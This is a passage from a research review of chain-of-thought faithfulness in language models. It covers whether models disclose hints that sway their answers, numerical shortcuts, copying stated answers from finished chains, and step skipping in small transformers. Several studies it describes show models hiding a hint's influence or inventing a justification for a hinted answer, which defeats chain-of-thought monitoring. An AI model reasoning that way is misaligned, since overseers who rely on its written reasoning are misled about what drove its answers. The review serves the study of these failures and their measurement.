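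The ouija board and the school memory differ from the training cues in more than wording, so the model must have learned more than to mention professors. It may still have learned a fairly narrow rule, such as commenting on any remark that favours an option. That rule would work for all twelve cues, but not for an influence that names no option, like the nationality of the loan applicants in Arditi and colleagues' experiment.

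Other results suggest that the learned skill has limits. Hase and Potts also tried cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Even when the large Qwen model was trained on four such cues and tested on the same four with new questions, its G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%. With cues in favour of an option, it rose from 34% to 72%. The model fitted its training examples perfectly in both cases. Hase and Potts suspect that the smaller gain is due to language models' difficulty with negation.

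Training also helped little when the model couldn't tell which factor to explain. In one version, the cue appeared only in the second question, so the model had to guess which cue it would see and say in advance how that cue would affect it. Hase and Potts also found that training on cues didn't transfer to more general changes to a question, or vice versa.

The content of the new chains also calls for caution. The model rewriting them was instructed to argue for its original answer first, then announce that it would change its answer because of the cue. This account makes behaviour easy to predict, but the rewriter added it after the answer existed. The trained model may therefore have learned to give an accurate warning without describing how it reached its answer.

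The reward can also affect how often the model follows a cue. Chains are most helpful to the simulator when the cue has changed the answer, so giving helpful chains more weight also rewards the model for following the cue. Hase and Potts chose a weight of five because it kept cue use roughly constant in large models, and they warn that a higher weight could increase cue use. A test that reported only how often the model disclosed the cue would miss this side effect.

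In a related test, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) asked models directly whether removing a hint would change their answers. The models had been trained to predict how other changes would affect their answers, but not in this setting. They did significantly better than the untrained model, and about as well as or slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts. Since Opus could make these predictions from the transcripts, a model doesn't need special knowledge of its own workings to succeed.

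### Does leaving out a hint make a chain unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out the hint may only make a chain of thought incomplete, whereas all of this work treats the omission as a fault. A model does many calculations in parallel, and a short text can't describe them all, so a chain of thought can omit the hint and still include other steps that mattered.

They gave three small models questions with a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata, or black squares marking an option. When a hint changed the answer, the chain failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. The researchers then applied two other tests to those chains:

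- They replaced the chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to it. In many settings this happened for more than 20% of the chains, and for one model it reached 60%.
- They made the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. If its answer without a chain then changed, the step reflected something the model relied on. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test had such a step.

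These results show that a chain of thought can affect the model's answer without mentioning the hint. The chain may still misrepresent how the model reached that answer, because a misleading argument can also influence what comes after it.

Another of their arguments uses repeated attempts. If a model produced n responses that followed the hint and c of them mentioned it, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is

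faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's opinion, this reached nearly 90% for Gemma after 16 attempts. It stayed below 50% for the other two small models, and barely rose for any of the three with the other hints. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the chains were incomplete, and the flat results as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

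The rise is weak evidence because this measure can't fall as k grows. If a model mentioned the hint in a random 13% of its responses, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A rate near zero would give a nearly flat line. Differences in how often the models mention each hint could therefore produce the whole pattern. In ordinary use, a monitor would see only one response and miss the hint 87% of the time.

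Their most direct evidence comes from swapping chains between prompts. Let x be the question, x_h the question with a hint, c the chain written without the hint, and c_h the chain written with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. Part of the hint's influence on the answer therefore passed through the chain.

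But a fabricated chain of reasoning would produce an indirect effect too. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It worked backwards and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 that led to 4. Putting that chain into a prompt without the hint would presumably make the model more likely to answer 4, even though nothing in the chain shows that the 4 came from the hint.

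Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought needn't describe every internal calculation, but they require it to disclose every critical cause, including any hint that changes the answer. They add that even if tests that check whether the chain mentions a hint overstate the problem, any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. They say a chain that leaves out a memorised shortcut may still be useful after further checks, but one that invents a justification for a hinted answer is actively misleading.

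The disagreement is therefore partly about what the chain is for. An incomplete chain can still help someone study how a model solves problems if its steps affect the answer, but a chain that omits a leaked answer is inadequate for monitoring leaks, whether or not it counts as unfaithful. A high mention rate does not establish faithfulness either, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the rest of the chain may still be irrelevant or omit other important causes.

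Mention rates are also hard to compare between studies because hints are presented differently and judges make mistakes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an automated grader in plain English, where an earlier study showed Python code, and warns that its more explicit hints may raise both hint use and disclosure. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but it caught only 31% of real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Their main findings held when they kept only chains with none of the hint's words.

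### New datasets with old shortcuts

Testing on another dataset doesn't always rule out narrow learning, because the same shortcut may work on both datasets, as it did with CLadder and CounterBench. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* examined this with ten models trained on SQuAD, where the task is to find a question's answer in a passage. One shortcut is to pick a phrase near words that also appear in the question.

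The researchers ranked the models by how little they relied on five such shortcuts, then compared this with their ranking by accuracy on each dataset. They also trained a new model on each dataset and measured how far its accuracy on SQuAD fell when a shortcut didn't apply:

| Dataset | Agreement between rankings (Kendall's τ) | Average relative fall after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.3% |
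| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (new questions) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Results on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions predicted shortcut use less well than results on new SQuAD questions. With ten models, τ has a standard error of about 0.25 if the rankings are unrelated, so neither dataset's τ is clearly different from zero. The other four values are higher but too close together to rank those datasets reliably.

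The last column shows that the datasets share shortcuts. A model trained on SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD, so a SQuAD model could score well on SearchQA by using the same shortcuts. Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, though, because a model trained on TriviaQA relied on them almost as much, yet TriviaQA was the best guide to which models used them. We therefore can't tell how well a dataset will work as a test from its source, or even from the shortcuts models learn from it.

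The same caution applies to the results on ARC, ETHICS and MedQA. These datasets cover very different subjects, but if the questions still have two options and a cue that favours one, a narrow rule about such cues would carry over to all three. The results do show that the model's disclosure of cues isn't limited to MMLU questions. To test for the narrow rule, an experimenter would also have to change the form of the cue.

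The letter puzzle could be one such test. The experimenter would give the broken prompts, where a correct answer normally depends on the direct rule, to three models: the untrained model, a copy trained to disclose professors' opinions, and a copy trained on the same questions without the opinions. The experimenter would record how often each model answered d and how often it disclosed using the direct rule in its chain of thought. If all three disclosed the rule equally often, the training on opinions would not have increased disclosure on this task, even if it had done so for ouija board hints.

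## Valid shortcuts: number tricks left unused and arithmetic steps skipped

Most of the hints in the disclosure experiments named an answer, and many of them were wrong. A number trick doesn't name the answer, but it can lead to the right one with less work if the model notices it. *SenseMath*, a benchmark from April 2026, tests whether models use such tricks. One item asks for 98 × 34 and offers the options 3322, 3342, 3332 and 3352. The long method multiplies by each digit and adds the results:

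98 × 4 = 392, 98 × 30 = 2,940, 392 + 2,940 = 3,332

The trick uses the fact that 98 is two less than 100:

100 × 34 − 2 × 34 = 3,400 − 68 = 3,332

Both methods are exact, so only the written working can show which one the model used.

Items come in matched sets with the same template and number of digits. A strong-shortcut item has a clean trick, a weak one has a trick that still leaves some work, and a control item is meant to have none. The control for 98 × 34 is 47 × 40, which isn't ideal because a model can work out 47 × 4 and add a zero. It also breaks the benchmark's own rule against control numbers divisible by 10. The 4,800 items use numbers of 2, 4, 8 or 16 digits and cover eight kinds of trick, some of which only estimate the answer and can lead to mistakes.

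The researchers gave each item to five models with three different prompts:

- The step-by-step prompt asks the model to show its reasoning step by step.
- The number-sense prompt asks for "only easy calculations" and tells the model to rely on intuition and estimation. It doesn't name a trick.
- The strict prompt forbids shortcuts and asks for every calculation digit by digit.

GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each response used a shortcut. These are the results for four-digit items:

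| Model | Shortcut use, step-by-step: strong / control | Shortcut use, number-sense: strong / control | Accuracy on strong items, number-sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% / 18% | 77% / 78% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20% / 1% | 68% / 70% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% / 25% | 86% / 88% | 72% |
| Qwen3-30B | 39% / 33% | 86% / 92% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% / 24% | 78% / 69% | 59% |

On strong items, the models used a shortcut in 20% to 39% of responses with the step-by-step prompt, 68% to 86% with the number-sense prompt, and 9% or less with the strict prompt.

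A human annotator who checked 100 responses labelled more of them as shortcuts than the automated judge did, but also found a large rise, from 40% to 88%. The prompt therefore clearly increases shortcut use, though the exact rates are uncertain.

### Unable to use a trick, or not choosing to

A model that doesn't use a trick may be unable to, or it may be able to but use another method. The number-sense prompt helps distinguish these cases because it leaves the problem unchanged. If the model uses a trick when given this prompt, inability doesn't explain why it used the long method before.

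Attempting a trick is not enough, since the model also has to get the right answer. The table gives a lower limit on how often both happened:

share solved with a shortcut ≥ shortcut use + accuracy − 100%

When encouraged to use shortcuts, GPT-4.1-mini reached the right answer with one on at least 68 + 96 − 100 = 64% of the items. With the step-by-step prompt, it used a shortcut on only 20%, so on at least 44% of the items it used one successfully when encouraged but didn't use one with the step-by-step prompt. The same calculation gives at least 34% for GPT-4o-mini and about 20% for each Qwen model, but only 6% for Llama. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, since each question has four options. Even so, GPT-4.1-mini could clearly use shortcuts but often didn't. Llama may often have been unable to make them work, since its accuracy on these items fell from 66% to 59% when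 the prompt encouraged them.

One number trick is to eliminate answer options that can't be right. For 70 × 16, a model can rule out 1123, 1119 and 1121 because the answer must end in 0. On four-digit problems of this kind, GPT-4o-mini never eliminated options with the step-by-step prompt but did so in 60% of responses with the number-sense prompt. Llama did so in only 4% of responses, even when encouraged.

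The number-sense prompt raised shortcut use about as much on control items as on strong ones, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the controls fell from 65% to 53%. The increase therefore doesn't show that a model can identify when a trick will work. With the step-by-step prompt, all five models used shortcuts 6 to 19 points more often on strong items than on controls, but with the number-sense prompt this difference disappeared or reversed in every model except Llama.

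Asking the models directly also revealed little about whether they noticed the tricks. When asked whether a problem could be solved significantly faster with mental arithmetic or a clever observation, GPT-4o-mini said yes to every item, including all the controls. The other models rejected at most 21% of the controls. If a model says yes to everything, its answers don't show whether it noticed the trick in 98 × 34, so it may use the long method because it missed the trick, even though it could have applied it.

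### When the prompt asks for steps

A model that multiplies digit by digit may just be following the step-by-step prompt, which calls for the same method that the test compares with a trick. *SenseMath* never gives models the question alone, so the 20% to 39% figure may not describe what they would do by default.

An earlier experiment has the same problem. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, gave three models six equations with a trick and six without. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, for example, the sevens cancel, leaving 5 + 9 = 14. When told to reason step by step, the models took an average of three steps on the problems they solved, whether or not there was a trick. Without that instruction they took one step, but we can't tell from a one-step answer how the model got it.

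Haq and colleagues attribute the extra steps to a mental set, a tendency to keep using a method because it worked before. They tested this by changing which kind of equation came first, but the order made no difference to the number of steps, so the instruction is a better explanation than habit.

Their accuracy scores are also doubtful, because three of the twelve printed answers are wrong. For example, the answer to 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6 is 16, but the paper gives 15. If the researchers scored with those answers, a model that solved every equation would be marked right on four of the six equations with a trick and five of the other six. GPT-4o got exactly those scores with step-by-step prompting, so its apparent weakness on the equations with a trick may come entirely from the answer key.

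Longer numbers make the long method more work, and models then use shortcuts more often without being encouraged to. In *SenseMath*, GPT-4.1-mini's rate of shortcut use on strong items with the step-by-step prompt rose from 16% with two-digit numbers to 57% with sixteen-digit numbers. But its rate on controls also rose, from 7% to 48%, so the gap was nine points at both lengths. The model seems to have estimated more overall as the arithmetic got harder, without getting better at noticing which problems had a trick.

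The matched controls also help show whether the tricks caused the accuracy gains. With eight digits, the number-sense prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on strong items from 80% to 95%, but accuracy on the controls rose even more, from 65% to 83%, so the gain on strong items may not have come from the tricks. Qwen3-30B gained 17 points on strong items and 5 on controls, which is better evidence that the tricks themselves helped.

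### Training on 500 problems

The researchers also checked whether training changes how often a model uses tricks. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested them on 200 others. Some copies trained on solutions that used tricks, some on long solutions and some on both. Others trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which moves a model towards one of two responses and away from the other. The table shows the share of responses that used a shortcut:

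| Training | Qwen, step-by-step | Qwen, number-sense | Llama, step-by-step | Llama, number-sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 36.5% | 5.5% | 44.5% |
| Trick solutions only | 11.5% | 32.5% | 3.5% | 57.5% |
| Long solutions only | 11.5% | 34.5% | 3.0% | 59.0% |
| DPO, tricks preferred | 11.5% | 33.5% | 3.5% | 48.0% |
| DPO, long solutions preferred | 8.5% | 34.5% | 4.5% | 51.0% |
| Both kinds of solution | 11.5% | 22.0% | 4.0% | 16.0% |
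| DPO on the combined set, tricks preferred | 11.0% | 23.5% | 4.5% | 12.0% |

With the step-by-step prompt, Qwen used a shortcut in 20 of 200 responses (10.0%) before training and 17 to 23 of 200 (8.5% to 11.5%) afterwards. Chance could easily explain these differences, and a change of less than about six percentage points would be hard to detect with a test of this size.

The copies trained on long solutions serve as controls for those trained on tricks. In Llama's case, they suggest that the tricks in the training data probably didn't cause its increase in shortcut use. With the number-sense prompt, training on trick solutions raised Llama's shortcut use from 44.5% to 57.5%, but training on long solutions raised it to 59.0%.

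With the number-sense prompt, training on both kinds of solution reduced shortcut use by at least 13 points in Qwen and 28 in Llama. So the steady 10% under the step-by-step prompt doesn't mean the training was too weak to change anything.

These results provide little evidence about exposure to the evaluation distribution. The models trained on MATH problems and were tested on different problems from MATH. They didn't train on *SenseMath* items, and the results don't separate test problems with a valid trick from those without one. GPT-4.1-mini classified only 171 of the 500 problems in a related set as suitable for number sense. If the test had a similar mix, an overall rate of 10% could be as high as 29% on the suitable problems.

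The study suggests that a small amount of practice on mathematics problems, even with tricks in the sample solutions, doesn't necessarily make a model use tricks more often on new problems. It doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained on thousands of products like 98 × 34, all worked out the long way. That model might stop using the trick even when encouraged to use it.

### Teaching one way to multiply

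A closer look at training on particular methods comes from Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*. They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, on one of three methods at a time:

- column multiplication, digit by digit with carries
- decomposition, such as 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36
- rounding and adjusting, such as 49 × 51 = 50² − 1 = 2,499

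The researchers measured a model's preference by the probability it assigned to an opening line describing each method. They then tested the untrained and trained models on 144 new problems, each built so that one method took the least work.

Training often changed which method the models preferred, but it mostly made their answers worse. The preference changed in 313 of 432 comparisons for the smaller model and 291 of 432 for the larger (three trained versions of each model on 144 problems). After training, the smaller model got 113 answers wrong that it had previously got right and corrected only one earlier mistake. The larger model got 117 newly wrong and corrected four.

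As a control, another version was trained on the general layout of written working, without any of the three methods. It also lost many more correct answers than it gained, so teaching a particular method can't be the whole reason for the losses, though Balter and colleagues don't report how large the control's losses were.

They conclude that the untrained models have a well-tuned internal way of selecting a method, but their preference data don't support this. On text problems, the preferred method matched the one the problem was designed for 34.0% of the time in the smaller model and 28.5% in the larger. A model that always preferred the same method would match about a third of the time. The untrained models may choose methods well in ways that the opening lines don't reveal, but the fall in accuracy shows only that this training damaged them.

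Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, repeatedly trained models to write shorter but still correct solutions. Models then trained on both complete and shortened solutions became more efficient without losing accuracy, and did as well or better on unfamiliar problems. However, a model that leaves a step out of its text may still do that step internally, so it isn't necessarily using a different method.

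### Following or skipping a written step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, edited the written steps of small transformers that they had trained from scratch on modular arithmetic. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96, and one less than 0 is 96. A typical example is

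2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The model receives the first expression, writes the middle one and gives the answer. It can validly compute the answer either from the middle expression, which takes one operation, or by ignoring it and working from the first, which takes two.

Suppose the experimenter replaces 18 with 50. A model that follows the written step will calculate 50 − 19 = 31, while one that skips it will still answer 96. Wang and colleagues repeat this with random replacements and report the interventional non-flip rate:

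INR = prompts where the answer stays the same / all prompts

If the answer stays at its original value on 900 of 1,000 prompts, the INR is 0.9, which means the model mostly skips the written step. An INR near zero means the model follows the step.

When the training data contained no errors, the INR was zero. Working directly from the prompt would have given the right answer on every training example, yet the model learned to use the written step. Wang and colleagues suggest that training favours the simpler calculation. When they reversed the order of the two expressions, the model still relied on the simpler one, so its position wasn't the reason.

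Errors in the training data could change this. In one experiment, the prompt contained a wrong number 1% of the time and the written step 10% of the time. The model went through three phases:

1. It followed the written step and reached about 90% accuracy, the most that the errors in that step allowed.
2. It began to compare the two expressions. When they disagreed, it gave nearly equal probability to every possible answer.
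3. It skipped the written step and reached about 99% accuracy.

When the researchers swapped the two error rates, the model kept following the written step. When both places had errors 10% of the time, it stayed in the middle phase. The same kind of model can therefore follow or skip its written reasoning, depending on which source was more reliable in training. Chance also plays a role, since models trained on different random samples of the same kind of data sometimes ended in different phases.

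These results show how training can produce a habit of following the steps, but not how it changes an existing one. A transformer with random weights can't do arithmetic at all, so there is no useful zero-shot control. The edited steps are also unusual for a model trained without errors, because its training data contained no written steps that contradict the prompt.

### Values that give away the result

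Wang and colleagues then tested a shortcut in the prompt itself. They changed the modulus to 38 and the format to

(a − b) × c → d × c → answer

Some of the prompts had a plus sign in place of the minus. The shortcut values were c = 0, c = 2 and c = 19, which is half the modulus. According to the researchers, the answer is then very likely to be 0, so a model can predict it before working out d. They conclude that models skip the written step more often when these values appear. (Their text says that the INR was lower on such prompts, but this seems to be a slip, since a low INR means following the step and their other measures point to more skipping.)

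The three values differ in usefulness. If c is 0, the answer is always 0. If c is 19, the answer is 0 when d is even and 19 when d is odd, so it depends only on whether a and b have the same parity. But if c is 2, the answer is 0 for just two of the 38 possible values of d, no more often than for any other even c except 0.

The bigger problem is that these values raise the INR even if the model never skips a step. Take (7 − 3) × 0 → 4 × 0 → 0. Replacing 4 with any other number leaves the answer at 0, so a model that follows the written step perfectly would be counted as skipping it. In general, a random replacement for d leaves the correct product unchanged with probability

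gcd(c, 38) / 38

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, and gcd(0, 38) is 38. This gives 100% for c = 0, 50% for c = 19 and about 5% for c = 2. If the three values are equally common, a model that always follows the written step would have an INR of about 52% on the shortcut prompts. On prompts with every value of c, its INR would be only about 8%.

So the INR would be much higher on the shortcut prompts even if models processed them the same way as other prompts. Another of the researchers' measures, how often a wrong written step still leads to the right answer, has the same flaw, because multiplying the wrong number by 0 still gives 0. The models may have skipped more steps on the shortcut prompts, but a higher INR alone doesn't establish that.

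A better test would use only c = 19 and always replace an even d with an odd one, or the reverse. In (7 − 3) × 19 → 4 × 19 → 0, changing 4 to 5 makes the product 95, which is 19 with this modulus. The model would answer 19 if it followed the changed step and 0 if it skipped it. When c is 0, no replacement for d can distinguish following the step from skipping it. The experimenter could instead change c in the written step alone, for example from 4 × 0 to 4 × 3, so that a model following the step would answer 12 rather than 0.

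### Two routes in the same prompt

Unlike the letter puzzle, none of these experiments presents a direct rule alongside a chain. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, where they trained small models from scratch to find paths through networks of linked points.

In one experiment, the models learned a single network of connected points during training and then wrote out paths between pairs of points. The training paths were a random sample of the valid ones, but the models' own paths were shorter on average. A simplified model seemed to choose each next point by how close it was to the goal.

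In another, the prompt showed two valid routes to the same goal, through different intermediate regions. The models were much more likely to take whichever route came first. Neither route skipped a region, so this didn't test shortcuts, but it shows that presentation order is a possible confound. In the letter puzzle, a model that uses whatever comes first would appear to prefer the chain, which is another reason to shuffle the rules.

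Other experiments with trained models use shortcuts that stop working at test time. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) trained models on chains of two linked records in the prompt. Depending on their training, models learned to ignore either the first record or the second, and both kinds failed when the test changed the relation they had relied on. Models trained on both the intermediate and final results could follow new chains. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, one planted shortcut was whether the answer fell at an even or odd position in the written working. Models that wrote out their reasoning usually kept following such patterns after they no longer predicted the right answer. These failures show what the models had learned, but not whether a model would ignore a shortcut that still worked.

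No published experiment appears to combine a valid direct rule in the prompt, an explicit chain, a model trained on such prompts and the same model before that training. The closest studies each lack at least one part:

| Study | Valid direct route | Explicit chain in the prompt | Trained on the tested task | Same model before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SenseMath* | On most strong items, but the model has to notice it | No | No, trained on MATH | Yes |
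| Balter and colleagues | Yes, but the model has to notice it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, by calculating from the prompt | No, the model writes the step | Yes | No, trained from scratch |
| Khona and colleagues | No, two routes of similar length | Yes | Yes | No, trained from scratch |

*SenseMath* could supply much of what is missing. An experimenter could fine-tune one copy of a model on strong items solved the long way and another on control items solved the same way, then test both copies and the original model on new items with all three prompts. If only the copy trained on strong items stopped using tricks, the likely cause would be its practice at using the long method when a trick was available. The number-sense prompt would help show whether that copy could still use a trick when encouraged to. To include an explicit chain, the prompt would also have to list the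 steps of the long method and state the trick as a rule.

Matton and colleagues varied how strongly a misleading shortcut predicted the label in training, from no link to a perfect one. A similar experiment could measure how much practice a model needs before it uses a valid trick, by varying the share of sample solutions that use the trick. If a model trained on equal numbers of trick and long solutions used the trick about half the time, and one trained only on long solutions never used it, the test would mostly measure the mix of solutions in the training data.

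## Following the written chain without computing it

Wang and colleagues changed a written step in the output of small arithmetic models and checked whether the answer changed too. Researchers use the same kind of test on full-sized language models. If the answer changes, the model used the chain, but it may only have copied the chain's last number.

### Cutting and altering the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran an early version of this test. A model with 175 billion parameters wrote chains for eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and the researchers changed the chains in four ways:

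- They cut the chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer.
- They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model write the rest, and asked for the answer.
- They reworded the start of the chain and let the model write the rest.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots.

Accuracy was no better with the dots than with no chain, and rewording the chains hardly changed it. The benefit of the chains therefore probably didn't come from the extra text alone or from information hidden in their wording.

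For the cuts and mistakes, the researchers recorded how often the answer stayed the same as with the original chain. They averaged this over the places where they had made the edit:

dependence on the chain = 1 − average share of unchanged answers

On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, dependence was 0.44 for cuts and 0.52 for mistakes. On the easier half of ARC, a set of science questions, it was 0.02 and 0.07. The model answered 96% of those questions correctly with or without a chain, so it rarely needed one. Larger models also tended to depend on the chain less. On seven of the eight sets, writing a chain changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the largest model's.

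One AQuA question says that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and asks what share of the whole population owns at least four. The answer is 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model continued the chain, calculated 6%, found that this wasn't an option and settled on 4.67%, although 7.2% is slightly closer. It then gave 4.67% as its final answer.

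The model did calculate here, while writing the rest of the chain. By the time it gave its final answer, the chain already named an option, so the model only had to repeat it. Lanham and colleagues avoided rewording whole chains because a chain almost always states its answer near the end, and the model would trivially repeat that answer.

### Copying the last number

In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) examined how models get a final answer from a finished chain. The main tests used three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B) and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Liu put a worked solution at the start of the model's response, added the marker that normally comes before the answer, and let the model fill in the number.

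On one problem whose answer was 72, Qwen answered 45 when Liu added "Therefore, the answer is 45" to a correct solution. When Liu instead removed the final step, so that the solution stopped before reaching 72, Qwen answered 72. Qwen could do the last step, but it copied the stated answer when the solution included one.

In a larger test, Liu replaced the correct answer with a wrong number wherever it appeared. A last line such as 48 + 24 = 72 might become 48 + 24 = 93. The table shows accuracy on problems that the models normally solved:

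| Solution shown to the model | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong earlier numbers, right answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Right earlier numbers, wrong answer | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Cut off, then a closing sentence without a number | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| No solution | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

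Errors in the earlier numbers hardly mattered if the solution ended with the right answer. When the solution ended with a wrong answer, Qwen and Llama copied it more than 90% of the time and Gemma 57% of the time.

Removing the wrong number raised Qwen's accuracy by 32 points, so copying had hidden some of its ability to finish the problems. But copying doesn't explain all of the fall from 100% to 7.6%. With nothing to copy, Qwen still failed on most problems, because it had to answer at once and often couldn't finish the calculation without writing it down. About three quarters of the cut solutions needed only one more operation. Qwen solved 45.1% of those and 22.5% of the rest.

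The shortcut is closer to repeating what the text presents as the answer than to repeating the last number. When the last position held a wrong number, Qwen copied it 89% of the time if the sentence called it the answer, 45% if the number stood alone, and 21% if it followed the word "Note". Llama's results were similar.

Liu also let the models write their own solutions. Their wrong answers matched the last number in the chain 94.5% of the time for Qwen, 95.7% for Llama and 90.5% for Gemma. Liu treats this as a sign of copying, but it would also happen if a model did the calculation, made a mistake, ended the chain with the wrong result and repeated it as the answer. The edited solutions are much better evidence because the wrong number in them didn't come from the model's own calculation. They show what happens when a model reads a finished solution, and Liu makes no claim about whether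 the models calculate while writing one.

### Differences between models

When Liu added a sentence with a wrong answer to an otherwise correct solution, Qwen and Llama copied the wrong number 87% to 95% of the time. Gemma did so only 12% to 19% of the time on problems where it could handle the format. When the added number was a subtotal from earlier in the solution, Qwen still copied it 86% of the time, but Llama only 25%. Larger models copied the added number less often. Qwen2.5-7B did so 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5% and 31.7%, depending on how Liu chose the number.

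A model can ignore the added number without recalculating the answer. The correct answer was still in the solution, one sentence earlier, so Gemma could have copied it. When Liu replaced the correct answer everywhere, Gemma's accuracy was 1.0%. The results for the larger models also come from the test with an added sentence, so those models could have copied the answer too.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) separately varied whether the reasoning and the final line ("The answer is …") were correct. Qwen2.5-3B scored 100% when both were correct, 95% when only the final line was correct, 40% when only the reasoning was correct, and 2% when both were wrong.

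This can mislead anyone who edits a chain to find which steps matter most. Corrupting the last third of a GSM8K solution lowered the same model's accuracy by 76 points, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. Most of that drop depended on the line that stated the answer, so it doesn't show that the last steps contain the important reasoning. After Garcia removed that line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Garcia also tested a set of artificial problems whose last steps didn't state the answer. Corrupting the first third of those solutions lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 70%.

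The effect seems weaker in larger models. When the reasoning was correct but the final line was wrong, Qwen2.5-7B always gave that line's answer, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. However, the two larger models were tested with a milder version of the wrong ending, so size may not explain the whole difference. Qwen2.5-32B scored 94% in this test but only 30% from the question alone, so it was clearly using the chain, but it may have copied the right number from the last correct step.

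Edits can also have effects unrelated to reasoning. In one version, Garcia replaced the final line with a sentence about verifying the computation, and Qwen2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers.

### Training data in which copying always works

If every worked solution in the training data ends with the right answer, copying that answer is never wrong, so training doesn't favour calculating over copying at the last step. Liu found the copying in base models too, so instruction tuning didn't create it. But the base models' training text probably included many such solutions, so they aren't untrained controls.

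*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* controlled the training data completely. Its small transformers learned from scratch to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. In the "copy-answer" experiment, each expression contained a long calculation with the result z. The model then had to square z twice and add another number, y:

answer = z⁴ + y, keeping the last digit

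In training, the researchers chose y so that the answer was always z:

y = z − z⁴, keeping the last digit

If z is 3, then z⁴ is 81, which leaves 1. The matching y is 2, so the answer is 1 + 2 = 3. A model can therefore get 3 by doing the final steps or by copying z from earlier in its chain. In the test that broke the shortcut, the researchers drew y without regard to z. With z = 3 and y = 6, the right answer is 1 + 6 = 7, but a model that copies z still answers 3.

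The model trained on complete written chains scored 100% on 300 new expressions from the training distribution. On 300 expressions with the link broken, it scored 7.0% and gave the shortcut's answer 92.7% of the time. Even the 7.0% it got right may not have come from calculation, since a model that always copied would be right about one time in ten if y were a random digit.

As with new CLadder questions, the ordinary test couldn't reveal the shortcut, because its new expressions followed the old rule for choosing y, so copying and calculating gave the same answers. Checking the final line of the chain wouldn't help either, because it would always be correct.

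The researchers suggest that a model tends to learn the simplest rule that fits its training data. In their idealised account, the learner picks

the shortest rule f such that f(x) is correct for every training example x

Copying one earlier number can be simpler than two squarings and an addition. Real training doesn't search for the shortest rule in this exact sense, but the results fit the account. The researchers planted five other shortcuts, such as the sum of three earlier results. With each one, the models trained on full chains scored at least 99.7% on the training distribution, and they gave the shortcut's answer 70% to 99% of the time once the shortcut stopped working.

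For comparison, the researchers trained a recursive model, which solves each part of the problem in a separate context and passes on only the result. At the final addition, its context contained z⁴ and y but not z. It scored 100% on the training distribution and 87.3% after the link was broken, so the new expressions were solvable. A closer trained control would also have learned from full chains, but with y unrelated to z from the start. In another experiment, models trained on full chains reached nearly perfect accuracy on ordinary expressions, so a general inability to do the arithmetic probably didn't cause the failure.

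### Harder tasks, more dependence on the chain

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had already answered correctly in several steps and edited one step to introduce an error. The edited step was a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain. They deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the final answer was wrong, they counted the error as having propagated. If it was right, the model had either openly corrected the error or not mentioned it.

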